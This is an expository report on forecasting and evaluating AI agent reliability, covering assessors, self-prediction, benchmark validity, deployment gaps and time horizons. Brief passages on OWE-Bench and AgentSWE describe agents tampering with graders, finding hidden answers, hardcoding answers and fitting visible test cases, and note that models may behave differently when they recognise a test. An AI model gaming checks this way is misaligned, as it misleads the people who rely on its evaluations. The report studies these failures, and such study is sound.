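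The strongest objection is that restriction gives up the main value of a taskable system, which is that it can be given new tasks. A company with 50 workflows would need 15,000 runs without a failure, 300 for each workflow, to support a claim that each fails less than 1% of the time, and it would have to repeat them after every change of model. Safety alone is also too easy a goal because a system that blocks every action could meet it, as Bensalem and colleagues admit.

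Supporters reply that the limits should depend on the possible harm. People can use a general assistant freely for drafts they will check, and keep strict limits for actions that are hard to undo. The World Economic Forum advises organizations to start with work in which mistakes are minor and reversible, and to expand an agent's authority as evidence accumulates. That evidence has to come from the kind of work the organization wants to add. An agent that has correctly handled 3,000 representative refunds of up to €100 has an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate for such refunds, but it has no record on refunds of €1,000.

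## Whether success on a new task can be predicted in advance

An airline whose agent has handled thousands of refunds of up to €100 may want to predict how well the agent would handle €1,000 refunds before letting it try any. A general capability scale, an ability profile or a learned description of the agent's abilities could each supply a forecast, but only if the agent's failures follow a pattern that carries over to new tasks. If they don't, the airline has to run the agent on a sample of the larger refunds and count the successes. People who expect erratic failures therefore tend to prefer such work samples.

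The airline needs a forecast of the agent's average success to decide whether to start using it for large refunds, and forecasts for individual refunds to decide which ones to check. Individual cases are harder to forecast, as ADeLe's results for o1 showed.

### How well people predict

People usually decide where to use a language model by trying a few requests and extrapolating. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extrapolate. In an online survey, participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

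For most random pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would prompt a revision. BERT predicted revisions with an AUROC of 0.81, which means that people extrapolate in a fairly regular way. People also react more to mistakes. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

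The researchers then used BERT as a stand-in for people and compared its expectations with the real answers of eight models. Their score gives credit for expecting success where the model succeeded and failure where it failed, with a weight of α on the failures. A user with that weight should rely on the model only if its expected chance of success is at least

α / (1 + α),

which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379).

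Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but at the 99% threshold all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated them from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. That threshold puts so much weight on failures that the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. On those questions, the stand-in for people predicted success a little over 60% of the time, both for GPT-4 and for Alpaca, a much weaker model. People were apparently bad at foreseeing the failures of all the models, and only slightly worse with GPT-4.

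Their theoretical argument, that a more capable model can make more mistakes in use, is more convincing. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of calculus, and if the work is split evenly between the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong. The same user would give the first model only arithmetic, which it always gets right.

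People also expect a system that can do hard tasks to manage easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They used additions, anagrams, questions about nearby cities, science questions and practical jobs such as rewriting a schedule, with 15 wordings for each kind. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people would expect an average person to fail it.

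Human expectations were a useful guide, since models generally gave fewer correct answers as the difficulty rose. But errors seldom disappeared, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 answered easy science questions almost perfectly, but no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty. In a second study, participants who judged whether the models' answers were right reliably caught errors only in easy additions and in many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

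Misplaced trust in an AI system can make people's own work worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some management consultants access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, these consultants worked about 25% faster than those without it. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. If they had known that this task was beyond GPT-4, they could have ignored its answers.

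All three studies used models from 2023 or earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. The researchers selected questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the models may do better on ordinary easy questions.

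Models therefore seem much more reliable on easy questions than they were in 2023, though they still make some errors. People could learn to predict where many of these errors occur, because 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. A user who knows this can check answers about pictures more carefully than answers about text. However, Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to forecast the models' results, so it is unclear whether users' expectations have improved along with the models.

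### How well assessors predict

An assessor can produce a forecast for every request before the system sees it. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) present *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark that compares assessors using 41 models' answers to 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro. They trained assessors on some of the questions and tested them on others. Each assessor used one of four methods to convert a question's text into numbers and one of three standard classifiers to process those numbers. This gave 41 × 4 × 3 = 492 model-assessor pairs.

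In most pairs, the assessor was about as good as guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The best score was about 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no better than always predicting the model's average success rate and 1 means perfect. The same assessors made worse predictions, especially in calibration, on the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard, which are quite different from MMLU-Pro's questions. The leading pairs also changed.

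These assessors were only simple baselines. ADeLe's demand ratings did better on unfamiliar benchmarks, but they were tested with different models and questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which an assessor predicted success on more than 100 tasks better than the tested models' own confidence did.

Faulty questions also limit how well any assessor can predict success. The researchers list five questions that GPT-4o got wrong although the assessor was very confident it would succeed. In one of them, a store has 3 boxes of shirts, with 4 packages in each box and 7 shirts in each package, and the model must choose another way to write the total, 3 × (4 × 7). At least three of the options are correct (21 × 4, 7 × 12 and 4 × 21), but only one is marked correct. The researchers attribute all five failures to the model, but in this case the question was at fault and the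 assessor's forecast was reasonable.

### Choosing which requests to reject

To use an assessor, one sets a threshold and gives the system only the requests whose predicted chance of success is above it. People, or a better system, handle the rest. A higher threshold reduces errors but also coverage, the share of requests the system handles. In the example below, an assessor has sorted 1,000 requests into four groups. For each group, the last two columns show what happens if the system handles that group and all the groups above it.

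| Predicted success | Requests | Successes | Coverage | Errors among accepted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 40% | 5.0% |
| 85% | 300 | 255 | 70% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 90% | 16.1% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 100% | 21.5% |

A user who can tolerate errors in 5% of accepted requests can give the system 40% of all requests, and one who can tolerate 10% can give it 70%. PredictaBoard ranks pairs of models and assessors by their coverage (the share of requests accepted) at error tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%.

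The best threshold depends on what errors cost. Suppose a person can handle a rejected request for €5, while an undetected error costs €50. The system should then handle a request only if the chance of failure is below 5/50, or 10%, so it handles only the first group. The 600 rejected requests cost €3,000 and the 20 errors cost €1,000, for a total of €4,000. Accepting the second group as well would raise the total to €4,750. Without an assessor, the cheapest option would be to have people handle every request, for €5,000.

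The assessor in this example has an AUROC of 0.81, higher than any of PredictaBoard's baselines. The next table shows how much the AUROC matters for a system that succeeds 75% of the time. The figures assume that the assessor's scores for successes and for failures form two bell curves of equal width.

| Errors tolerated | Coverage with an AUROC of 0.70 | Coverage with an AUROC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
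| 20% | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 24% | 67% |
| 5% | 3% | 42% |

With an AUROC of 0.70, the assessor is useful mainly to someone who can tolerate many errors. PredictaBoard's results were similar. The best model was right 75% of the time, and the best pairs had good coverage at an error tolerance of 20%. Coverage fell drastically at 10% and was close to zero below 5%.

These calculations also depend on calibration, which tends to get worse on unfamiliar tasks. If requests with a predicted success rate of 95% actually succeeded 80% of the time, a fifth of the accepted requests would fail, and the user would not find out until someone checked the results.

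### How well systems predict their own success

Asking the system for its own forecast takes little effort and needs no training data. This works well for requests that are impossible in principle. In *Defining Boundaries*, Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024) gave models a mixture of requests that a text-only model can carry out and ones it can't, such as dusting a bookshelf. GPT-4's stated confidence separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 before it attempted any of them. GPT-4 had also written those requests, but the AUROC was still 0.941 on a set written by GPT-3.5.

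Success is harder to forecast on a kind of task that the system can sometimes do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence seemed to decline as the Claude models became more capable, but the other two families showed no such trend. Even so, most Claude models were worse than several Llama and GPT models at telling which tasks they would solve.

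Overconfidence can be much larger in agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates after a review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. The estimates were best calibrated when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs. Agents' confidence also predicted success poorly on the airline tasks in the Princeton reliability study.

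If a system is always overconfident by about the same amount, users can correct for it. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports forecasts that models made from descriptions of command-line tasks before taking any action.

| Model | Overestimate, first benchmark | Overestimate, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

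All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but not by enough. If a user had measured the overestimate on the first benchmark and subtracted it from the forecasts on the second, the corrected forecasts would have been only 2 or 3 points too high. This is a good result for forecasting averages, but both benchmarks consist of command-line tasks, and the same correction might not work for other kinds of tasks, such as legal research.

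Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence estimate does not help to decide which requests to hand over, because it leaves their order unchanged. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examines how well confidence ranks different tasks and how well it ranks attempts at the same task, using small Qwen models in a simulated household. In the first few steps, the agents' confidence distinguished tasks they would do well from those they would do badly, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But before the first step, it could not distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.53. An agent like this could help its user avoid certain tasks, but it could not warn that it was about to fail at a task it usually completes.

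### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model that declines a question is in effect forecasting that it would get it wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests this with difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

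The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part, on the questions it did not answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort had a rate of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%.

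A rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not get right, not to 59% of all questions. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, out of the 21% it did not get right, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The rate is this high because the model often guesses when it does not know the answer, though this happens on relatively few questions.

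A low rate can also be misleading, because it does not count questions that a model declined but would have answered correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Gemini's 4% means that it rarely guesses wrongly, but it may still decline many questions it would have answered correctly. Someone choosing a model for legal research would also need to know its accuracy.

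Artificial Analysis (2025) blames guessing partly on benchmarks that reward models for attempting every question by not penalising wrong answers. The company accepts that attempts which may fail can be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. Its own overall index still gives more weight to knowledge than to caution. In the version released in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations for 5%.

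### Forecasts registered in advance

Assessor studies usually simulate a new task by withholding some old results. The researchers decide what to withhold, and they can change their method after seeing how well it predicts. Having forecasters register their predictions before anyone tries the system on a new kind of work would be a stronger test.

For example, if nobody has yet used the system for insurance, testers could draw 300 insurance claims at random and have four forecasters estimate the probability that the system will succeed on each one. One forecaster would use the system's general capability score, another would compare its ability profile with ratings of each claim's demands, the third would be an experienced claims handler, and the fourth would be the system itself. The testers would then run the system on the claims and compare the forecasts with the results. As a baseline,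 they could use the system's average success rate on earlier work as the forecast for every claim.

If the system succeeded on 75% of the claims, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for its success rate and about 0.06 for an AUROC of 0.75. This is precise enough to tell a useful forecast from guessing, but only for insurance claims. To find out whether forecasts carry over to new work in general, the testers would need to repeat the exercise with many kinds of work. A method no better than the baseline, with an even chance of beating it each time, would beat it on at least nine of ten kinds of work only about 1% of the time.

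If forecasts based on ability profiles passed such a test, users could assign some new tasks after much less testing; otherwise, they would need a new work sample for each kind of task. The result could differ between fields or change with the next model.

The airline could run a small version of this test. Its staff could estimate the agent's chance of success on each of 50 past refund requests for about €1,000, then have the agent process copies of them in a test system. Fifty requests are too few to establish that the agent is safe to leave unattended, but they would probably show whether the forecasts were 30 percentage points too high.

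## Whether test results hold in deployment

Suppose the airline's agent handles 45 of the 50 copied refund requests correctly. The staff now have a result for the kind of work they want to hand over, so they no longer need to predict the agent's performance from other tasks. They still have to decide whether it would also get 90% of next month's requests right, when customers are waiting, the accounts are real and nobody has looked up the correct answers beforehand.

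People who favour testing on samples of real work generally expect a test to predict performance in use better the more closely it resembles that use. If a prediction fails, they look for the difference between the test and the job, and build a better test. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, doubt that this is enough. They accept benchmarks for tracking progress and for low-stakes uses. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they consider a high score necessary but not sufficient. They judge a system by whether the people who use it get better at reaching their goals, which a test of the system alone can't measure.

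### Tests that measure something else

If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). Results on a reasoning benchmark should also agree less closely with results on a benchmark of something else, such as knowledge (discriminant validity). A benchmark that fails either check may not measure what its name suggests.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models on up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and calculated how closely the models' rankings agreed. They left out eight benchmarks, four because the best models barely beat the median and four because of problems with answer format.

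Model rankings on benchmarks of the same capability were correlated, but about as strongly as rankings on benchmarks of different capabilities. For instance, a model's rank on a reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on knowledge benchmarks as well as it predicted its rank on other reasoning benchmarks. Among safety benchmarks, even those with the same label often had correlations near or below zero. The benchmarks most clearly succeeded in distinguishing refusal of harmful requests from refusal of harmless ones. Models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of answering harmless ones, as the designers of the latter tests had expected.

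The researchers also found benchmarks that seem to measure something other than what their labels say. BBQ, for example, is meant to test social bias with questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

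A strong general factor would produce the result for capabilities even if every benchmark were sound, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove it. Their study is therefore a reason not to treat a "reasoning" score as evidence about reasoning in particular, but it is not a reason to ignore the score. The study also compares tests only with other tests, and two benchmarks can agree perfectly even if neither predicts well how a system will handle an airline's refunds.

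Most benchmark designers have not checked whether test results hold in deployment. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles presenting these benchmarks, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

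One of the review's examples shows how the choice of questions can unintentionally mislead. The American mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The review's percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same articles agreed only moderately. The review also predates work-sample benchmarks such as Agents' Last Exam and ShellBench.

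### Systems that fit the test too closely

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data include its questions or answers. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the questions and would otherwise succeed with probability p. Its expected score is

S = m + (1 − m) · p.

If a system has memorised the answers to a quarter of a test's questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly, it scores 70%. On new questions of the same kind, its score would fall to 60%. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. This figure doesn't measure how much contamination has occurred.

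An agent can also exploit the grader, for instance by editing the code that checks its work or finding the hidden answers. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,912 runs by 14 recent models on 26 long engineering tasks and found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because grading was done separately with clean copies of the checking code. Eight runs earned points through other exploits, and the researchers set those scores to zero. Exploitation therefore seems to be a small problem on a well-guarded benchmark, though the leaks in the Princeton group's GAIA harness show that guards are easy to get wrong.

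A system can fit a test too closely without cheating. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written description of another agent and asked them to build it. The builders could try their work on two example cases, and the researchers then ran the finished agent on six unseen cases. In 11 of 50 such runs, the builder's final score on the examples was at least 90 out of 100, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One builder had written the answers to its two examples into the program.

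Part of this drop comes from the design of the test. The unseen cases deliberately covered requirements that were in the written description but not in the examples. Five tasks allow a fairer comparison because their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, builders improved an existing agent, and the average gain was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on unseen ones. In the worst case, a builder added keyword rules for the categories of task it could see, which raised the score on those categories by 59.4 points and lowered it on the others by 15.1. The builders were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several DeepSeek and Qwen models, all behind today's leading models.

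Newer models have the same problem. In OWE-Bench, agents could usually test their work on some provided cases before the researchers graded it on hidden ones with the same scoring rule. All the models did worse on the hidden cases, by an average of 18 points, while the agents had predicted a drop of only 5.5 points. Instructing them to check each change against the provided cases did not improve their hidden scores, probably because the extra checks tested the same things as before.

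The drop was smaller when the two sets of cases were more alike. On the nine tasks where the researchers had drawn both sets in the same way, it averaged 10.6 points, and on five of them it was at most 3.1 points. On tasks where the hidden cases differed by design, it averaged 23.8 points. In one such task, agents had to detect faults in machines from their vibrations, and the hidden cases came from machines that were not in the provided data. Every solution scored perfectly on the provided cases, but scores fell by around 70 points on the hidden ones.

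Cole and colleagues call this drop the "deployment gap", though it covers only part of the difference between a test and real use. The hidden cases are still test cases, with clear instructions, an automatic grader and no customer. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and hiding the cases would not prevent that.

### Results for one harness, one run and one set of tasks

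An uncontaminated test of the right ability still gives a result for particular tasks in a particular harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how much this matters for leaderboards, using 22 agent benchmarks. Their method, generalizability theory, splits the variation in results into parts. Some of it comes from lasting differences between models, and some arises because certain tasks or harnesses happen to suit certain models. The reliability of a ranking of models is

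V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MH/n_H + V_E/(n_T · n_H)),

where V_M is the variance between models, V_MT is the variance from tasks that suit some models better than others, V_MH is the same for harnesses, and V_E is everything left over. The benchmark has n_T tasks and n_H harnesses. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models.

Suppose V_M and V_MH are both 1, V_MT is 2 and V_E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability is 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because adding tasks doesn't reduce V_MH/n_H. Keeping the 50 tasks and adding two more harnesses would raise it to 0.77.

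On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, the added tasks would have raised reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. But rankings of complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and harness, had a reliability of at least 0.93 on all nine benchmarks.

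This is encouraging for a company that will use the same model and harness as the leaderboard, but discouraging for one that will put the model into its own harness. The estimates of how much harnesses matter are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three of them. The figures also describe the order of the systems, and Hardy and colleagues found that the scores themselves, which matter to a user who needs a success rate of 90%, were much less reliable.

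Results can differ greatly even when the model and harness stay the same. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol add the same feature to a tutoring program three times, and the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The instructions can also affect the score. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with the eight-hour limit, although 38 of the 48 runs with that limit finished within four hours. The model apparently planned less work when it believed it had less time. A company that sets tighter deadlines than the benchmark did may therefore get worse work, even if the agent never runs out of time. Like ShellBench's comparison of harnesses, these findings suggest that a score applies to the whole set-up tested, so a change to any part of it, including a model update, is a reason to test again.

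### Work that passes but is not usable

Automatic tests check whether a program does what the task asked. Its maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and avoids breaking anything else. In *Research Update* (2025), METR's own staff compared test results with a manual review that included documentation, formatting and the agent's own tests. This first comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model.

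In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the changes used in the main comparison had already passed its automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. They did not know who had written each change.

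The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their judgments were noisy or their standards had risen. METR allowed for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's work, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the rates from automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had only stylistic faults, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

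The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because each had only one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises the work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. But the study does show that code could pass an automatic test and still be rejected by the person responsible for it, so a user has to choose which of the two counts as success.

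A newer benchmark, *SWE-Gate* (2026), gives similar results. It checks whether a repair fixes the fault and also meets the task's other constraints. Of 644 repairs that fixed the fault, 221 (34.3%) violated a constraint. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models tested, 67 of 227 did (29.5%).

Test scores can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI points out that the tests in coding benchmarks often come from one particular change to a program, and may reject a different solution that works equally well.

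### Trials with developers

A system can produce acceptable work and still not save anyone time, because someone has to explain the task, wait for the result and check it. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

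METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. This time AI appeared to reduce working time, by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early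 2026, but that the trial is weak evidence of how much.

Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem, since nobody can hold the best tasks back. Participants in METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable users needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus users reached after eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The newer model was clearly more useful to people, but the study tested only one task.

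Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. A US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and many developers had to go back to Opus 4.8. Projects accepted these developers' work at nearly the same rate as before, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a Harvard paper by Yining Hua. Starting to use a coding agent at all made a much larger difference than the choice of model.

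These findings can both be true, because writing code is only one step in producing software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the work needed revision. A better model may not help much if a team's reviewers are already overloaded, so the benefit depends on the team as well as the system.

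### The analysis of 28 deployments

Mondal and Bhardwaj argue from 28 cases in education, healthcare, software and law that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic. They identify three causes: the benchmark measures a convenient stand-in for usefulness, it measures only the short term, or its average hides failures for particular groups.

A health-care algorithm used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed. Predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected this.

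The cases are much weaker as evidence of how often tests fail. The paper doesn't explain how the cases were found or chosen, and it lists only failures, so a reader can't tell whether they come from 30 deployments or 30,000. It also gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. The argument is about generative AI, but many of the cases involve other systems, such as hospital alarms, a tenant-screening score and a tool for predicting reoffending. A few cases don't describe deployments. For AI summaries, for example, the paper cites older research showing that people remember more when they have to recall material themselves, and infers that summaries would plausibly interfere with this.

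The cases are best read as a list of possible faults. Someone designing a test can use the list to check whether each fault could occur in their own work.

Their proposed measure is also broader than a success rate. They define utility as

U = C_after − C_before,

where C is a set of measures of what a person can do, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they remember. The "before" value can also be what the person could do at the same time without help. A tutoring system could answer every question correctly and still have a negative U if its students learned less. A school should certainly measure this. For the airline, which mainly wants correct refunds, the success rate covers more of what matters.

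### Where tests have been a good guide

The same studies contain evidence that tests do predict later results. METR also had maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the automatic tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a change for only one of these problems. Failing the tests was therefore a good sign that a change was unusable, but passing them didn't establish that it was usable. Where this holds, a benchmark score is a rough upper limit on the share of usable first attempts. It won't hold where tests are as strict as the ones OpenAI describes.

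Comparisons between systems also carry over better than success rates do. In OWE-Bench, the 18-point drop hardly changed the order of the 14 models, and the rankings on provided and hidden cases had a correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, whose score fell by 35 points and which would have ranked fifth on the provided cases instead of eighth. Hardy and colleagues found that combining nine benchmarks, adjusting for tasks and harnesses, gave a ranking that agreed fairly well with four benchmarks they had not used. Those comparisons covered only 6 to 20 models each, and again they involved tests, not deployment.

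A company can therefore put some trust in a test to choose between two agents, provided it runs them in its own harness. It should be more cautious about using the test to decide whether the chosen agent is good enough, because that depends on the success rate in use, which these studies found hardest to predict from test results.

### Comparing tests with real use

To find out how closely success rates in a test match those in real use, researchers need to measure both for the same system, with the same definition of success. They also need to change one thing at a time, or they won't know what caused a drop. The airline could do this in four steps, with staff checking every refund before it takes effect. The success rates here are invented.

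| Requests | Where the agent works | Who judges success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | Test system | Automatic check | 90% |
| Test set | Test system | Staff | 81% |
| New requests | Test system | Staff | 75% |
| New requests | Live system | Staff | 72% |

In this example, the test overstates success by 18 points: 9 from a lenient automatic check, 6 from unrepresentative requests, and 3 from conditions in the live system. The airline could correct most of this by improving the check and choosing new test requests. However, the margin of error on the 6-point difference would be about 6.6 points with 300 requests in each set, or about 3.6 with 1,000.

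The new requests have to be a random sample. METR (2026) notes that data from everyday use are plentiful and cover many kinds of work, but usually have selection effects. If staff give the agent only the requests they expect it to handle, its measured success rate will be higher than its success rate on all requests. To also measure how much the agent helps staff, the airline could randomly assign some requests to employees with the agent and others to employees without it, then compare time and errors.

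Settling the general disagreement would take similar comparisons across many kinds of work, not just one airline's results. If success rates usually fell by about the same amount between test and use, people could subtract that amount from new test results, and those who trust better tests would be largely right. But if the drop varied as much as it did between tasks in OWE-Bench, from about 3 to 70 points, each new use would need its own supervised trial.

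## Whether reliability rises with capability

Running a supervised trial for every new use is a lot of work, and better models may make it unnecessary. People will need to find a system's limits this way for only a few more years if failures become rare and easy to predict as systems get more capable, but indefinitely if more capable systems keep failing on scattered tasks that nobody would have predicted.

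Newer models clearly fail less often on the tasks that older models attempted. The disagreement is about whether the remaining failures will stay erratic. The Princeton reliability study found that reliability rose much more slowly than success rates, which is a reason to expect that they will. METR's measurements are the main reason to expect otherwise.

### Falling failure rates on tasks that were once hard

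In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. By April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file. Each pair of horizons determines METR's fitted curve for that model, and the curve gives the failure rate at any task length. Between the two models, the failure rate calculated this way fell from 20% to about 3% on 15-minute tasks and from about 50% to about 9% on one-hour tasks. The comparison is approximate because METR enlarged its task set between the two measurements.

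METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If METR is right, models will eventually become reliable at any particular task. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 5.6 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings. At METR's current estimate of 129 days per doubling, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 11 months after reaching 50%.

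OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports similar progress within the company, with its researchers' agents handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often. It also says OpenAI now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those successes are therefore weak evidence that the agents could work unattended.

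### The constant-hazard model

A 50% success rate is too low for most unattended work, so users need to know how much shorter a task must be before a model does it reliably. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. This chance is called the hazard. The agent's success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and its 50% horizon T is its half-life:

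P(t) = 2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. One would expect this if a task were a chain of steps, each with its own risk of failure, and the agent could not recover from a failed step.

Solving for the task length at which the success rate is p gives

t_p = T · log₂(1/p).

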